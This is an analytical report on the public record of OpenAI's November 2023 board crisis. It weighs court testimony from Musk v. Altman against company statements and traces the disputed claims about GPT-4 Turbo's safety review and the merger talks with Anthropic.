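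OpenAI did respond to the earlier questions, telling the House Democrats that it was building an automated way to shut AI systems down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). People can now check whether the company builds it. But a reply to members of the minority party carries less legal risk than testimony, because section 1001 covers inquiries that a committee has authorised and may not cover replies to members writing on their own.

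It is unconfirmed whether an executive of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has described a board decision to Congress under oath. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023, so the official record of that hearing is a sensible place to start looking.

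## Adversarial bias weighed against corporate confidentiality

The Senate hearings revealed little about what OpenAI's directors discussed before they fired Altman, so anyone studying the firing relies mainly on the court file in *Musk v. Altman* and OpenAI's own statements. Both are slanted, because lawyers add to a court file to win the case and a company publishes what it is willing to disclose.

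### What the lawyers wanted to prove

Musk's lawyers wanted testimony that Altman had deceived people, so Molo had Sutskever confirm the memo's accusation of lying. But in the pages made public, Molo did not ask whether Sutskever had checked what Murati told him.

Eddy asked about the memo because OpenAI wanted it to look unreliable, and she also wanted the directors to look unfit. After Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, she asked him where Toner and McCauley lived, how often they came to the office and whether he considered them experts in AI safety. He never answered the last question and could say little about the others. He said both women had attended board meetings in person "from time to time" and seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations. In the released pages, Eddy did not ask the same questions about D'Angelo, who had cast the same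 vote but kept his seat.

Eddy then turned to Anthropic. Sutskever had "vague knowledge" that Toner had once had a connection with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He believed that Holden Karnofsky had been associated with it too, and he agreed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. These connections are very weak evidence about why Toner voted as she did. Eddy was trying to embarrass the old board, but her next questions produced useful evidence about its deliberations. Sutskever described a call that weekend in which the directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger. OpenAI had not mentioned the call in its summary of the WilmerHale review.

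Sutskever's lawyer objected that none of this mattered to the lawsuit. Eddy replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. Musk had won that ruling to get documents about Altman's firing, and OpenAI was now using it to question the directors' competence.

Neither Toner nor McCauley was a party to the trial, so no lawyer in the courtroom had the job of explaining why the board had acted reasonably, and jurors saw the two women only in video extracts that the litigants' lawyers had picked. Musk shared their interest in showing that Altman had misled people, but he gained nothing from showing that the directors had prepared carefully, or from explaining why they chose Shear or what they hoped to get from Anthropic. OpenAI had good reason not to bring out favourable evidence on any of these points. If the old board has a better defence than the one in the court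 record, it may never have come up at the trial.

The legal claims also limited what jurors could learn about the directors' main responsibility, the mission of beneficial AI. Musk's lawyers called the computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify about the technology's risks. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled before the trial that he could discuss those risks in general and companies' incentives to press ahead despite them, but she would not let him talk about catastrophe or extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*. Jurors could hear that Altman had misled people about a safety review, but they heard much less to help them judge how dangerous that was.

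A witness who knows something useful about a board may get few questions about it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. In the cross-examination that Piedmont Exedra reported, OpenAI's lawyers asked her about computing power. They wanted her to agree that AI development needs enormous amounts of it, which helped them explain the deals with Microsoft.

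### A plaintiff with a competitor

Musk's AI company, xAI, competes with OpenAI and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public at the time of the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Musk wanted Altman and Brockman off the board and more than $130 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit. Gold and colleagues noted that a ruling in his favour could have disrupted OpenAI's planned share sale. Musk therefore stood to gain commercially from a finding against Altman, whatever his other reasons for suing.

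Musk tried to keep xAI's business and its 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets out of the trial, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely refused. She wrote in the pretrial order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California that his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue", though she would not allow a mini-trial on xAI's articles of incorporation. Musk also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of his cross-examination, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). When his lawyer, Molo, called it ironic that OpenAI wanted to stop the jury hearing about extinction, the judge replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology".

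A plaintiff's motive affects which documents lawyers ask for, which lines they quote and how they describe them, but it doesn't change what is in a document such as Brockman's journal. Musk's interest in the outcome is a good reason to distrust his lawyers' summaries, but not to dismiss emails or the concessions that OpenAI's own people made under questioning. OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion, had at least as much money at stake as Musk did.

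### How far litigation corrects itself

Each side in a lawsuit can cross-examine the other's witnesses and publish the lines the other left out, as OpenAI did with the journal. Judges can order people to hand over material they would rather withhold, as Hixson did with the Brockman memo. Witnesses who lie risk perjury charges. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who had no basis for them.

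These correctives work best on points that someone in the case wants to contest, and they don't work on subjects that both sides would rather avoid. The public knows how much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati because OpenAI had a reason to find out.

Cross-examination only partly corrected for bias in the expert evidence. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case. His criticism of Altman's conduct rested on Molo's assumption that the accusations were true. In the cross-examination that Piedmont Exedra described, Microsoft's lawyer did not challenge that assumption. He pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more. The exchange may have mattered for Musk's claims,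 but it did not help establish whether Altman had misled his directors.

A court finding would have been the strongest corrective, but the court made none on these matters, and nobody with the power to decide has weighed Toner's and McCauley's testimony against Altman's. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never reached the accusation that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, or OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which Law360 described as an argument that Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff to create a rival. According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*, Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, but that finding concerned only lateness.

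### What a company can leave out

When OpenAI publishes something about its board, it chooses the subject, timing and wording. Readers can't make it answer follow-up questions, and they usually can't see the records behind the statement. They also can't tell whether a fuller text exists, as the confusion over WilmerHale's supposed report showed.

| | Court file | Company's published account |
|---|---|---|
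| Who picks the subject | The parties, through their claims, and the judge | The company |
| Who picks the extracts | Opposing lawyers, who have seen much of each other's evidence | The company |
| Who can challenge it | The other side, with the witness under oath | Critics, but they can't compel an answer |
| Access to the originals | Partial | Usually none |
| What tends to be missing | Subjects that neither side gains from raising | Whatever the company prefers not to discuss |

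The one real advantage of company investigations is their access to people. WilmerHale's lawyers could question people on both sides of the firing with no seven-hour limit and no arguments about relevance. Some of those people may have been franker in a private interview than they were in front of a competitor's lawyers, but almost none of what they said reached the public.

A reader can allow for a lawyer's bias, because the lawyer's aim is obvious and an opponent has usually replied. Omissions are much harder to allow for, because the reader doesn't know what is missing or how much it matters. The WilmerHale summary, for example, left out the old board's talks with Anthropic about a merger. The court file is therefore the better source for a board's reasons, despite its partisanship. A company's statement is good enough for who joined or left the board and when, because those facts are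 easy to check and the company has little to gain by misstating them.

### The case for keeping board papers private

Directors may speak more freely, admit ignorance and change their minds if they don't expect their words to become public. Fear of exposure has affected how people at OpenAI communicate. Sutskever sent his memos by disappearing email in case they leaked, and some employees reportedly avoided a Slack channel about Helion because their messages might end up in court. If people write less down when they expect disclosure, releasing more records now could make future records less complete.

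Central banking offers a rare test of this argument. In 1993 the committee that sets US interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay of about five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) also found more conformity, but it found signs of better preparation too, and concluded that the improvement probably outweighed the harm. The committee doesn't decide whether to fire its own chairman, so these results may not apply to a boardroom crisis. Still, they suggest that disclosure does reduce candour, but that this loss alone doesn't settle the case for confidentiality.

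OpenAI's history raises a different problem for the argument. Frank discussion may require privacy, but privacy clearly wasn't enough to produce it there. The board met in private throughout 2023, yet the directors' main complaint was that Altman had not been candid with them. Four of the six directors then kept their own discussions from the other two.

Staff have their own reasons to want confidentiality. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that texts between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became material for memes and parody songs during the trial. Sutskever's unchecked claim that Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman is also public now, and Brockman may reasonably resent that. An employee who reports a chief executive's behaviour has even better reason to want her name withheld. But a company can describe behaviour without naming junior staff. Keeping records from the public also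 does little to protect an employee who mainly fears her own boss, particularly if WilmerHale did refuse its witnesses confidentiality.

Security is the strongest reason for secrecy, but it applies to the least material. A board paper about weaknesses in how a company guards its models could help someone steal those models. Little of what lawyers read out about November 2023 posed that risk, since most of it concerned who had told what to whom.

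Legal exposure probably explains much of the directors' reticence at the time. If they had publicly called Altman a liar, he might have sued them for defamation. California law protects testimony in a lawsuit from defamation claims, so Toner and McCauley could answer much more freely in a deposition than in a press release. A company also has to worry that plaintiffs in other cases will quote its statements against it. But this argument is weak as a defense of secrecy, because it justifies the most secrecy when the facts are worst.

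These reasons justify delay and redaction much better than permanent silence. OpenAI could publish a factual account of what the old board alleged and what WilmerHale found on each point, leaving out junior employees' names and the lawyers' advice. It would risk losing privilege over some of the material it withheld, which is a serious drawback, but its directors are free to accept that risk.

### What researchers have learned from released documents

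The best-known archive of documents from lawsuits came from the tobacco industry. In 1998, cigarette makers settled suits by Minnesota and then other states, and the settlements required them to open millions of pages of internal files. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps more than 14 million industry documents online. Historians and health researchers can read a damning memo alongside the letters, drafts and budgets around it, so they depend much less on what a lawyer chose to quote. The archive still has gaps. Judge Gladys Kessler, who ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades, also found that they had destroyed some documents and misused privilege to hide others.

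Nothing comparable exists for OpenAI. Historians, like the rest of the public, have only the exhibits that lawyers attached to motions or showed to jurors.

For *Law as Source*, the law professor Roy Shapira interviewed forty investigative reporters and examined the winners of the Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting from 1995 to 2015 to study how journalists use legal documents. These documents played a crucial role in over half of the winning projects. Reporters valued them because they contained internal emails that nobody would have volunteered, and because a journalist who reports a court document accurately is largely safe from a libel suit. One reporter called the phrase "according to court documents" a "rhetorical device" and conceded that such documents add credibility "rightly or wrongly". The same caution applies to the Altman memo, parts of which gained authority from appearing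 in a deposition even though Sutskever had never checked them. The prizewinners are also all successful stories, and Shapira acknowledges that he could not examine the stories that secrecy prevented.

Shapira's earlier work, *Reputation Through Litigation* (2016), explains why Musk could lose and still damage Altman. He argued that the process of a lawsuit usually reveals more than its outcome. Bankers Trust, a large American bank, won a series of legal battles, but the evidence about its culture badly hurt its reputation. Shapira wrote that people who follow a case closely have usually seen the important facts before the judge rules. This fits *Musk v. Altman*, where the verdict contained no new information about the board. Olivier Beddeleem builds on Shapira's research in *Law and Reputation* and lists judicial certification of the information as one of the conditions for a lawsuit to affect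 a company's reputation. The accusations about Altman's honesty have only a weak form of that certification, because he denied deceiving the board and no court resolved the dispute.

Shapira's best example is a lawsuit over the huge payoff that Disney's board approved for its departing president, Michael Ovitz. In 2005 a Delaware judge cleared the directors of liability but criticised several people harshly. Shapira noticed that the six who were criticised most had all left Disney or were leaving. He argued that this helped the company, which could treat the failure as part of its past. Disney also announced strong earnings on the day of the ruling, and many newspapers ran the two stories together. Law firms told their clients about the legal rules, business papers presented the result as good for Disney, and general newspapers concentrated on the judge's harsh remarks.

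Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Three of the four directors who fired Altman lost their seats, and the company then published a summary that criticised their haste while its new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. The summary came out on the day Altman rejoined the board, so reporters had two stories to cover at once. Blaming people who have left is convenient but not always unfair, and Toner admitted most of the procedural failings herself. The Disney case gives readers a reason to ask whether the people who stayed received the same scrutiny, but the WilmerHale summary contains too little detail about Altman's conduct to answer that.

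### Why OpenAI's record is so much deeper

The public knows so much about OpenAI's board because Elon Musk, a very rich co-founder, sued the company and took the case to trial. Most plaintiffs settle. Shapira explains in *Law as Source* that defendants will pay extra for confidentiality, and a plaintiff who receives a good offer may not care whether anyone else learns the facts. The Boston Globe could document the Catholic Church's cover-up of child abuse partly because one lawyer, Mitchell Garabedian, refused to sign secret settlements. The Next Web reported that Musk tried to settle two days before the trial. If OpenAI had agreed, neither Altman nor Sutskever would have appeared before a jury.

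Another of Musk's disputes shows that a case can easily end before it produces much evidence. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through former employees. A judge in San Francisco found that xAI had failed to show OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that she dismissed the suit in June 2026 and gave xAI no further chance to amend its complaint. She ruled on whether xAI had alleged enough, so no witness had to defend a decision at trial. The dispute concerned recruitment, not either company's board.

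The most promising material on xAI's board is in *Musk v. Altman*. Gonzalez Rogers declined to exclude 14 exhibits about xAI, including deposition testimony, but she considered them relevant to Musk's motives and to how far xAI and OpenAI compete, not to how xAI's directors oversee him. If xAI's former finance chief was right about the disappearing messages, a future plaintiff might also find less to read at xAI than Musk's lawyers found at OpenAI.

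Lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta have revealed more about managers than about directors. In a copyright case, authors obtained an internal Meta memo recording that its AI team had approval to use a library of pirated books after an "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. The memo is evidence about the chief executive, but it doesn't show whether Meta's board knew. Anthropic, which authors also sued over pirated books, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion instead of going to trial. Meta's directors went on trial in Delaware that July over users' privacy, not AI, but the parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the relevant board would be Alphabet's. DeepMind comes up in the Musk file, for example in an email in which Musk doubted that OpenAI was a "serious counterweight" to it, but this shows only what a competitor thought.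 What else the dockets contain about any of these boards is unconfirmed. Delaware's Court of Chancery would be a sensible place to start looking.

Shareholder lawsuits may eventually make the record less uneven. Delaware judges tend to let large cases against directors reach discovery even when the plaintiffs will probably lose, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Reputational Theory of Corporate Law* (2015), and in May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were all planning share sales. But companies can respond to that risk by keeping disputes out of court. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf if they own less than a set stake of up to 3 per cent. Shapira (2020) warned that arbitration clauses have moved many workplace disputes out of open court, so journalists can no longer follow them.

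What the public learns about a board's decisions therefore depends heavily on whether someone has the money, legal standing and persistence to sue. Bad governance makes a lawsuit more likely, but so does a quarrel between founders, and a badly run board whose members get along may never face one. The thin record on Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind is not evidence of either good or bad oversight by their directors. Anyone comparing the boards would do better to start with documents that all the companies have, such as charters, bylaws and conflict-of-interest policies, than with the embarrassing emails that only OpenAI has had to produce in such numbers.

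## Two disputed claims traced through the record

Two stories about OpenAI's board in November 2023 have spread widely. One is that Altman misreported what the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, had said about whether a new model needed a safety review. The other is that the directors considered merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic after they fired Altman. Sworn testimony supports both stories, but people retelling them have added details that no witness is known to have sworn to.

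### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

On 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4. Altman's critics accuse him of telling Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model could skip review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), when Kwon had said something different.

Altman lied to Murati only if he made the statement, it was false, and he knew it was false. People often add that the model was released without review. That is a separate claim, because he could have lied even if the DSB eventually reviewed the model.

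Sutskever gave the episode its own section in his memo, titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". At his deposition, he conceded to Eddy that he got the story and its screenshots from Murati and had not asked Kwon. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Eddy asked whether Altman's discussions with Kwon had in fact disturbed Kwon, which suggests that the memo described Kwon as disturbed. Sutskever answered only that he had got the information from Murati "and I believed it". His testimony is good evidence that Murati was making the accusation in 2023, but he had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman or Kwon said.

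In the video that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go to the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No." Peters reported that she had checked with Kwon and found "misalignment" between his account and Altman's. To be safe, she then made sure that the model went through the DSB. Peters doesn't name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, because the details closely match the memo's section on that model.

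Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her. But whether Altman's statement was false depends on what the lawyers had told Altman, and nothing in her reported testimony indicates that she heard that conversation. Kwon might have given Altman a casual opinion and Murati a more careful one. Altman might have mistaken a vague remark for clearance. Or he might have relied on a different lawyer, since by Murati's account he cited the legal department, and she checked with Kwon. Her testimony most naturally suggests that Altman's statement was false, but it doesn't rule out these other explanations.

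Kwon could clear up most of this by giving his own account, but it is unconfirmed whether he has ever done so, in a deposition or in public. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and still works for Altman, now as chief strategy officer. If he was giving Altman legal advice about the company's obligations, OpenAI might also claim privilege over what he said.

The next best evidence would be a message Kwon wrote at the time, and one may exist. In the deposition extracts that Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley if Altman's "misrepresentation" about the legal department was one of the incidents behind the firing. She said yes, and added that "we saw screenshots to that effect", but did not say whose words were in them. A message from Kwon denying that he had cleared the model would greatly strengthen the accusation, while one from Altman to Murati would prove that he made the statement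 but not that it was wrong. The place to check in the full memo is the page stamped 531, where the lawyers found this section.

Altman said little about the matter in his reported testimony. Field and Lopatto describe Molo confronting him with Sutskever's and Murati's views of his honesty, but they report no question about Kwon or GPT-4 Turbo. When Molo asked about McCauley's accusation of a toxic culture, Altman said he did "not hear" her testimony, according to Futurism. Questions about other people's opinions of him are easy to answer with a general denial, whereas a question about one message to Murati on one date would have been much harder to avoid. If nobody asked Altman that question, his silence on the incident is not a concession.

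### Why repeated reports are not added evidence

The GPT-4 Turbo accusation appears in Sutskever's memo and in the testimony of Murati and McCauley. The Wall Street Journal printed it in March 2025, and reporters covering the trial repeated it. Most of these accounts trace back to Murati, so they are not independent of one another.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

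odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose someone starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a claim is true, and hears a report that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 1. A second, independent report of the same quality triples them again, to 9 to 1. But if the second person only repeats what the first one told him, he would do so whether or not it was true, so his report leaves the odds at 3 to 1. The figures are illustrative and are not estimates of how reliable any of these witnesses is.

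| Number of reports | Odds if all are independent | Odds if the later ones repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 (75%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| 2 | 9 to 1 (90%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| 3 | 27 to 1 (96%) | 3 to 1 (75%) |

Sutskever's report of the Kwon episode almost entirely repeats Murati's account, because he believed her and checked with nobody. It is less clear whether McCauley's report is independent. She testified that Sutskever had emailed her "dozens of pages of examples" of Altman's behaviour, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report. If all she knew about GPT-4 Turbo came from that email, she adds nothing to Murati's account. But if the email contained a genuine message from Kwon, that message is a second source, because it would not depend on Murati's memory, though Murati would still have chosen which of his messages to pass on.

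The Journal's article can't count as independent either, unless someone finds out where it got the story. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to its reporter, Keach Hagey, and did not know who had. Her source could have been Murati, or anyone who had read the memo.

The memo repeats Murati's complaint, but it also shows that she was making it before the firing, when there was no lawsuit and she had not yet founded a competing company. That counts against the theory that she invented it later, so it may justify giving her own report more weight, say by multiplying by four instead of three, but not multiplying by three a second time.

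The same caution applies to Altman's accusers in general. Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said Altman wasn't trustworthy, DW reported. Their statements would be powerful evidence about his character if they were describing their own dealings with him, but much weaker if they had only heard the same few stories. It would also be circular to use the GPT-4 Turbo episode to help establish a pattern of lying, then cite the pattern as proof that he lied about GPT-4 Turbo.

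The evidence that Altman made the statement to Murati is strong. She heard it herself, swore to it, and had been saying so since 2023, and no report of the trial includes a denial from him. The statement was probably wrong, because she asked the person best placed to know. It is still unproven that Altman knew it was wrong, and the word "lying" in Sutskever's heading is accurate only if he did.

The claim that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review is probably false. The Mendocino Voice reported that Molo asked his expert witness, David Schizer, to assume it. But Murati, the only witness known to have described the review first-hand, swore that she made sure it happened. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quoted Schizer as saying that "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen", without mentioning the assumption. A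 reader could easily mistake the quote for an expert's finding that no review took place. The DSB's records would show whether the review finished before the launch.

### The GPT-4 features and the release in India

Two other accusations involve the same safety board, and people confuse them with the one about Kwon.

| Subject | What critics accuse Altman of | Best public evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
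| GPT-4 features | Telling directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements when it had approved only one | McCauley's testimony that his statement was a factor in the firing | The DSB's decisions |
| GPT-4 in India | Not telling directors that Microsoft had gone ahead without DSB approval | Testimony from Toner, McCauley and Rosie Campbell | When Altman found out |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Telling Murati that the lawyers had said no review was needed | Murati's testimony | Kwon's account |

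The accusation about GPT-4's features dates from winter 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the features as "somewhat controversial" and reports that Toner later learned the DSB had approved only one. McCauley's sworn answer is narrower. The lawyer asked her about Altman's "representation" that the DSB had approved all three features, and she replied that it was a factor. Neither of them said in that exchange that the representation was false, though the directors would hardly have held a true one against him. This should be the easiest of the three accusations to check, because it requires only Altman's message to the directors and a record of what the DSB approved.

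The witnesses agree on the basic event in India. Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 there through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it. Toner and McCauley described what is almost certainly the same episode. None of the three is known to have seen the release, and they may all have learned of it from the same internal discussion, so their agreement could be weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. But Microsoft was a defendant with lawyers in the courtroom, and press accounts of the trial do not record them disputing the release.

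Business Insider combined two of these accusations, reporting that McCauley said Altman had misrepresented the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". In the deposition extracts, McCauley answered one question about a GPT-4 test in India and a separate question about GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers. The combined version is far more damaging than either accusation because it suggests that Altman's false statement allowed an unreviewed model to reach the public, which no witness is known to have said.

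All three accusations bear on the finding, in OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The GPT-4 Turbo episode hardly contradicts it, because if Murati is right, the DSB reviewed the model, and the directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty. The features episode is also mainly about what Altman told people. The India episode comes closest to a product-safety concern, since people used a system that the DSB had not approved. But Campbell testified that the model itself did not present a huge risk and that she was worried about the precedent.

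Toner's testimony also gives a reason not to treat a DSB review as proof that a model was safe, or a missed review as proof that it was dangerous. She compared making AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test them, and described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Field and Lopatto).

All three episodes therefore fit the narrow reading of WilmerHale's finding, that the directors distrusted what Altman said about safety checks but did not think any product was dangerous. WilmerHale may well have investigated these episodes. Sutskever testified that the investigators interviewed him, and he could have told them about Kwon, though only second-hand. Whether they also asked Kwon is unconfirmed. If they did, OpenAI's board may have known since early 2024 whether the GPT-4 Turbo accusation is true.

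### The merger talks with Anthropic

Eddy asked Sutskever at his deposition whether any director had heard from Anthropic in November 2023. He said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. Then she asked about a merger proposal, and he said he did know about that. He described two calls, on Saturday 18 November or possibly the Sunday. On the first, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. On the second, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was on both calls, so he has first-hand knowledge of what people said, but not of how the contact began.

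Toner has given two accounts. In video testimony shown to jurors, she said the board had discussed a merger and the possibility of Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive. She thought it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto. In a social media post after Sutskever's deposition became public, she had denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger. The post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, was not written under oath, but her denial was specific and other participants could have contradicted it.

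It is unconfirmed whether McCauley has described the talks, or whether Anthropic has given any account of its own.

| Question | Sutskever, under oath | Toner | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did talks take place? | Yes, he was on the call | Yes | Established |
| Who began them? | He didn't know | Not her | Open |
| Who favoured a merger? | He opposed it; the others were "a lot more supportive" | "Worth considering" (under oath); the others were not supportive (in her post) | His opposition is well supported; the others' views are disputed |
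| Why did they end? | Anthropic raised practical obstacles | No reported explanation | Weak |

**Whether talks took place.** Sutskever and Toner both took part in the board's discussions, and neither is repeating the other's account. They also disagree sharply about the details, so they are unlikely to have coordinated their stories. This evidence is much closer to the 9 to 1 case than anything in the GPT-4 Turbo accusation. Toner also had some reason to play the talks down, because Eddy was using them to suggest that she was too close to Anthropic.

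Some descriptions of the talks go well beyond this. Marketing AI Institute called them a "failed plot" and wrote that the deposition showed how close OpenAI had come to merging with its main competitor. Sutskever testified that the discussions lasted "extremely briefly", and no witness is known to have described terms, a draft agreement or a vote. He also said the proposal came after the firing. His testimony therefore does not support the idea that the directors removed Altman to merge with Anthropic, although it can't rule out earlier conversations he didn't know about.

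**Who began the merger talks.** Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, only that she told the other directors about the proposed merger. He went on to say that "they reached out with a proposal", which sounds as if Anthropic made the first move, but he had just said that he didn't know. Marketing AI Institute wrongly reported that he had identified Toner as suggesting the merger. Her denial therefore contradicts press accounts of his testimony more than the testimony itself.

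Reuters reported that same week, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger and Altman's job. This suggests that the board made the approach, but it is unclear whether Reuters' sources were on the calls or heard about them secondhand. Another director or an intermediary could have made the contact before Toner passed on the news. The directors' phone records and messages from that Saturday would be better evidence than a witness's memory two years later.

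Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence that he opposed a merger, a view he repeated at trial, but it is weaker evidence of what the other board members wanted. He said at first that they were a lot more supportive than he was, then that "at the very least, none were unsupportive". He recalled Toner as the most supportive, but could not definitely remember anyone arguing for a merger.

The gap between him and Toner may be smaller than her denial suggests. A director who strongly opposed a merger could easily have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to discuss it for support. Toner's phrase "worth considering" fits that explanation, and it is much weaker than saying she wanted the merger. The only public evidence of D'Angelo's and McCauley's views is the conflicting impressions of two colleagues, so it would be wrong to report as settled that the board favoured a merger.

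The evidence about Anthropic's attitude is even thinner. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic "initially" expressed excitement, and correctly attributed this to Sutskever. But Sutskever recalled Anthropic's leaders expressing excitement and raising practical challenges on the same call. The word "initially" suggests a later change in attitude that he did not describe.

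Sutskever believed that the merger proposal failed because of obstacles Anthropic had raised, but he did not know what they were. Marketing AI Institute suggested that they probably involved the two companies' agreements with investors. This is plausible, since Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI while Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic, but it is the outlet's guess, not testimony. Reuters' sources said simply that Amodei had declined both the merger and the job. He might have declined because of the obstacles, or he might have mentioned obstacles as a polite way to decline. Only Amodei and his colleagues could say which, and none of them is known to have testified about it.
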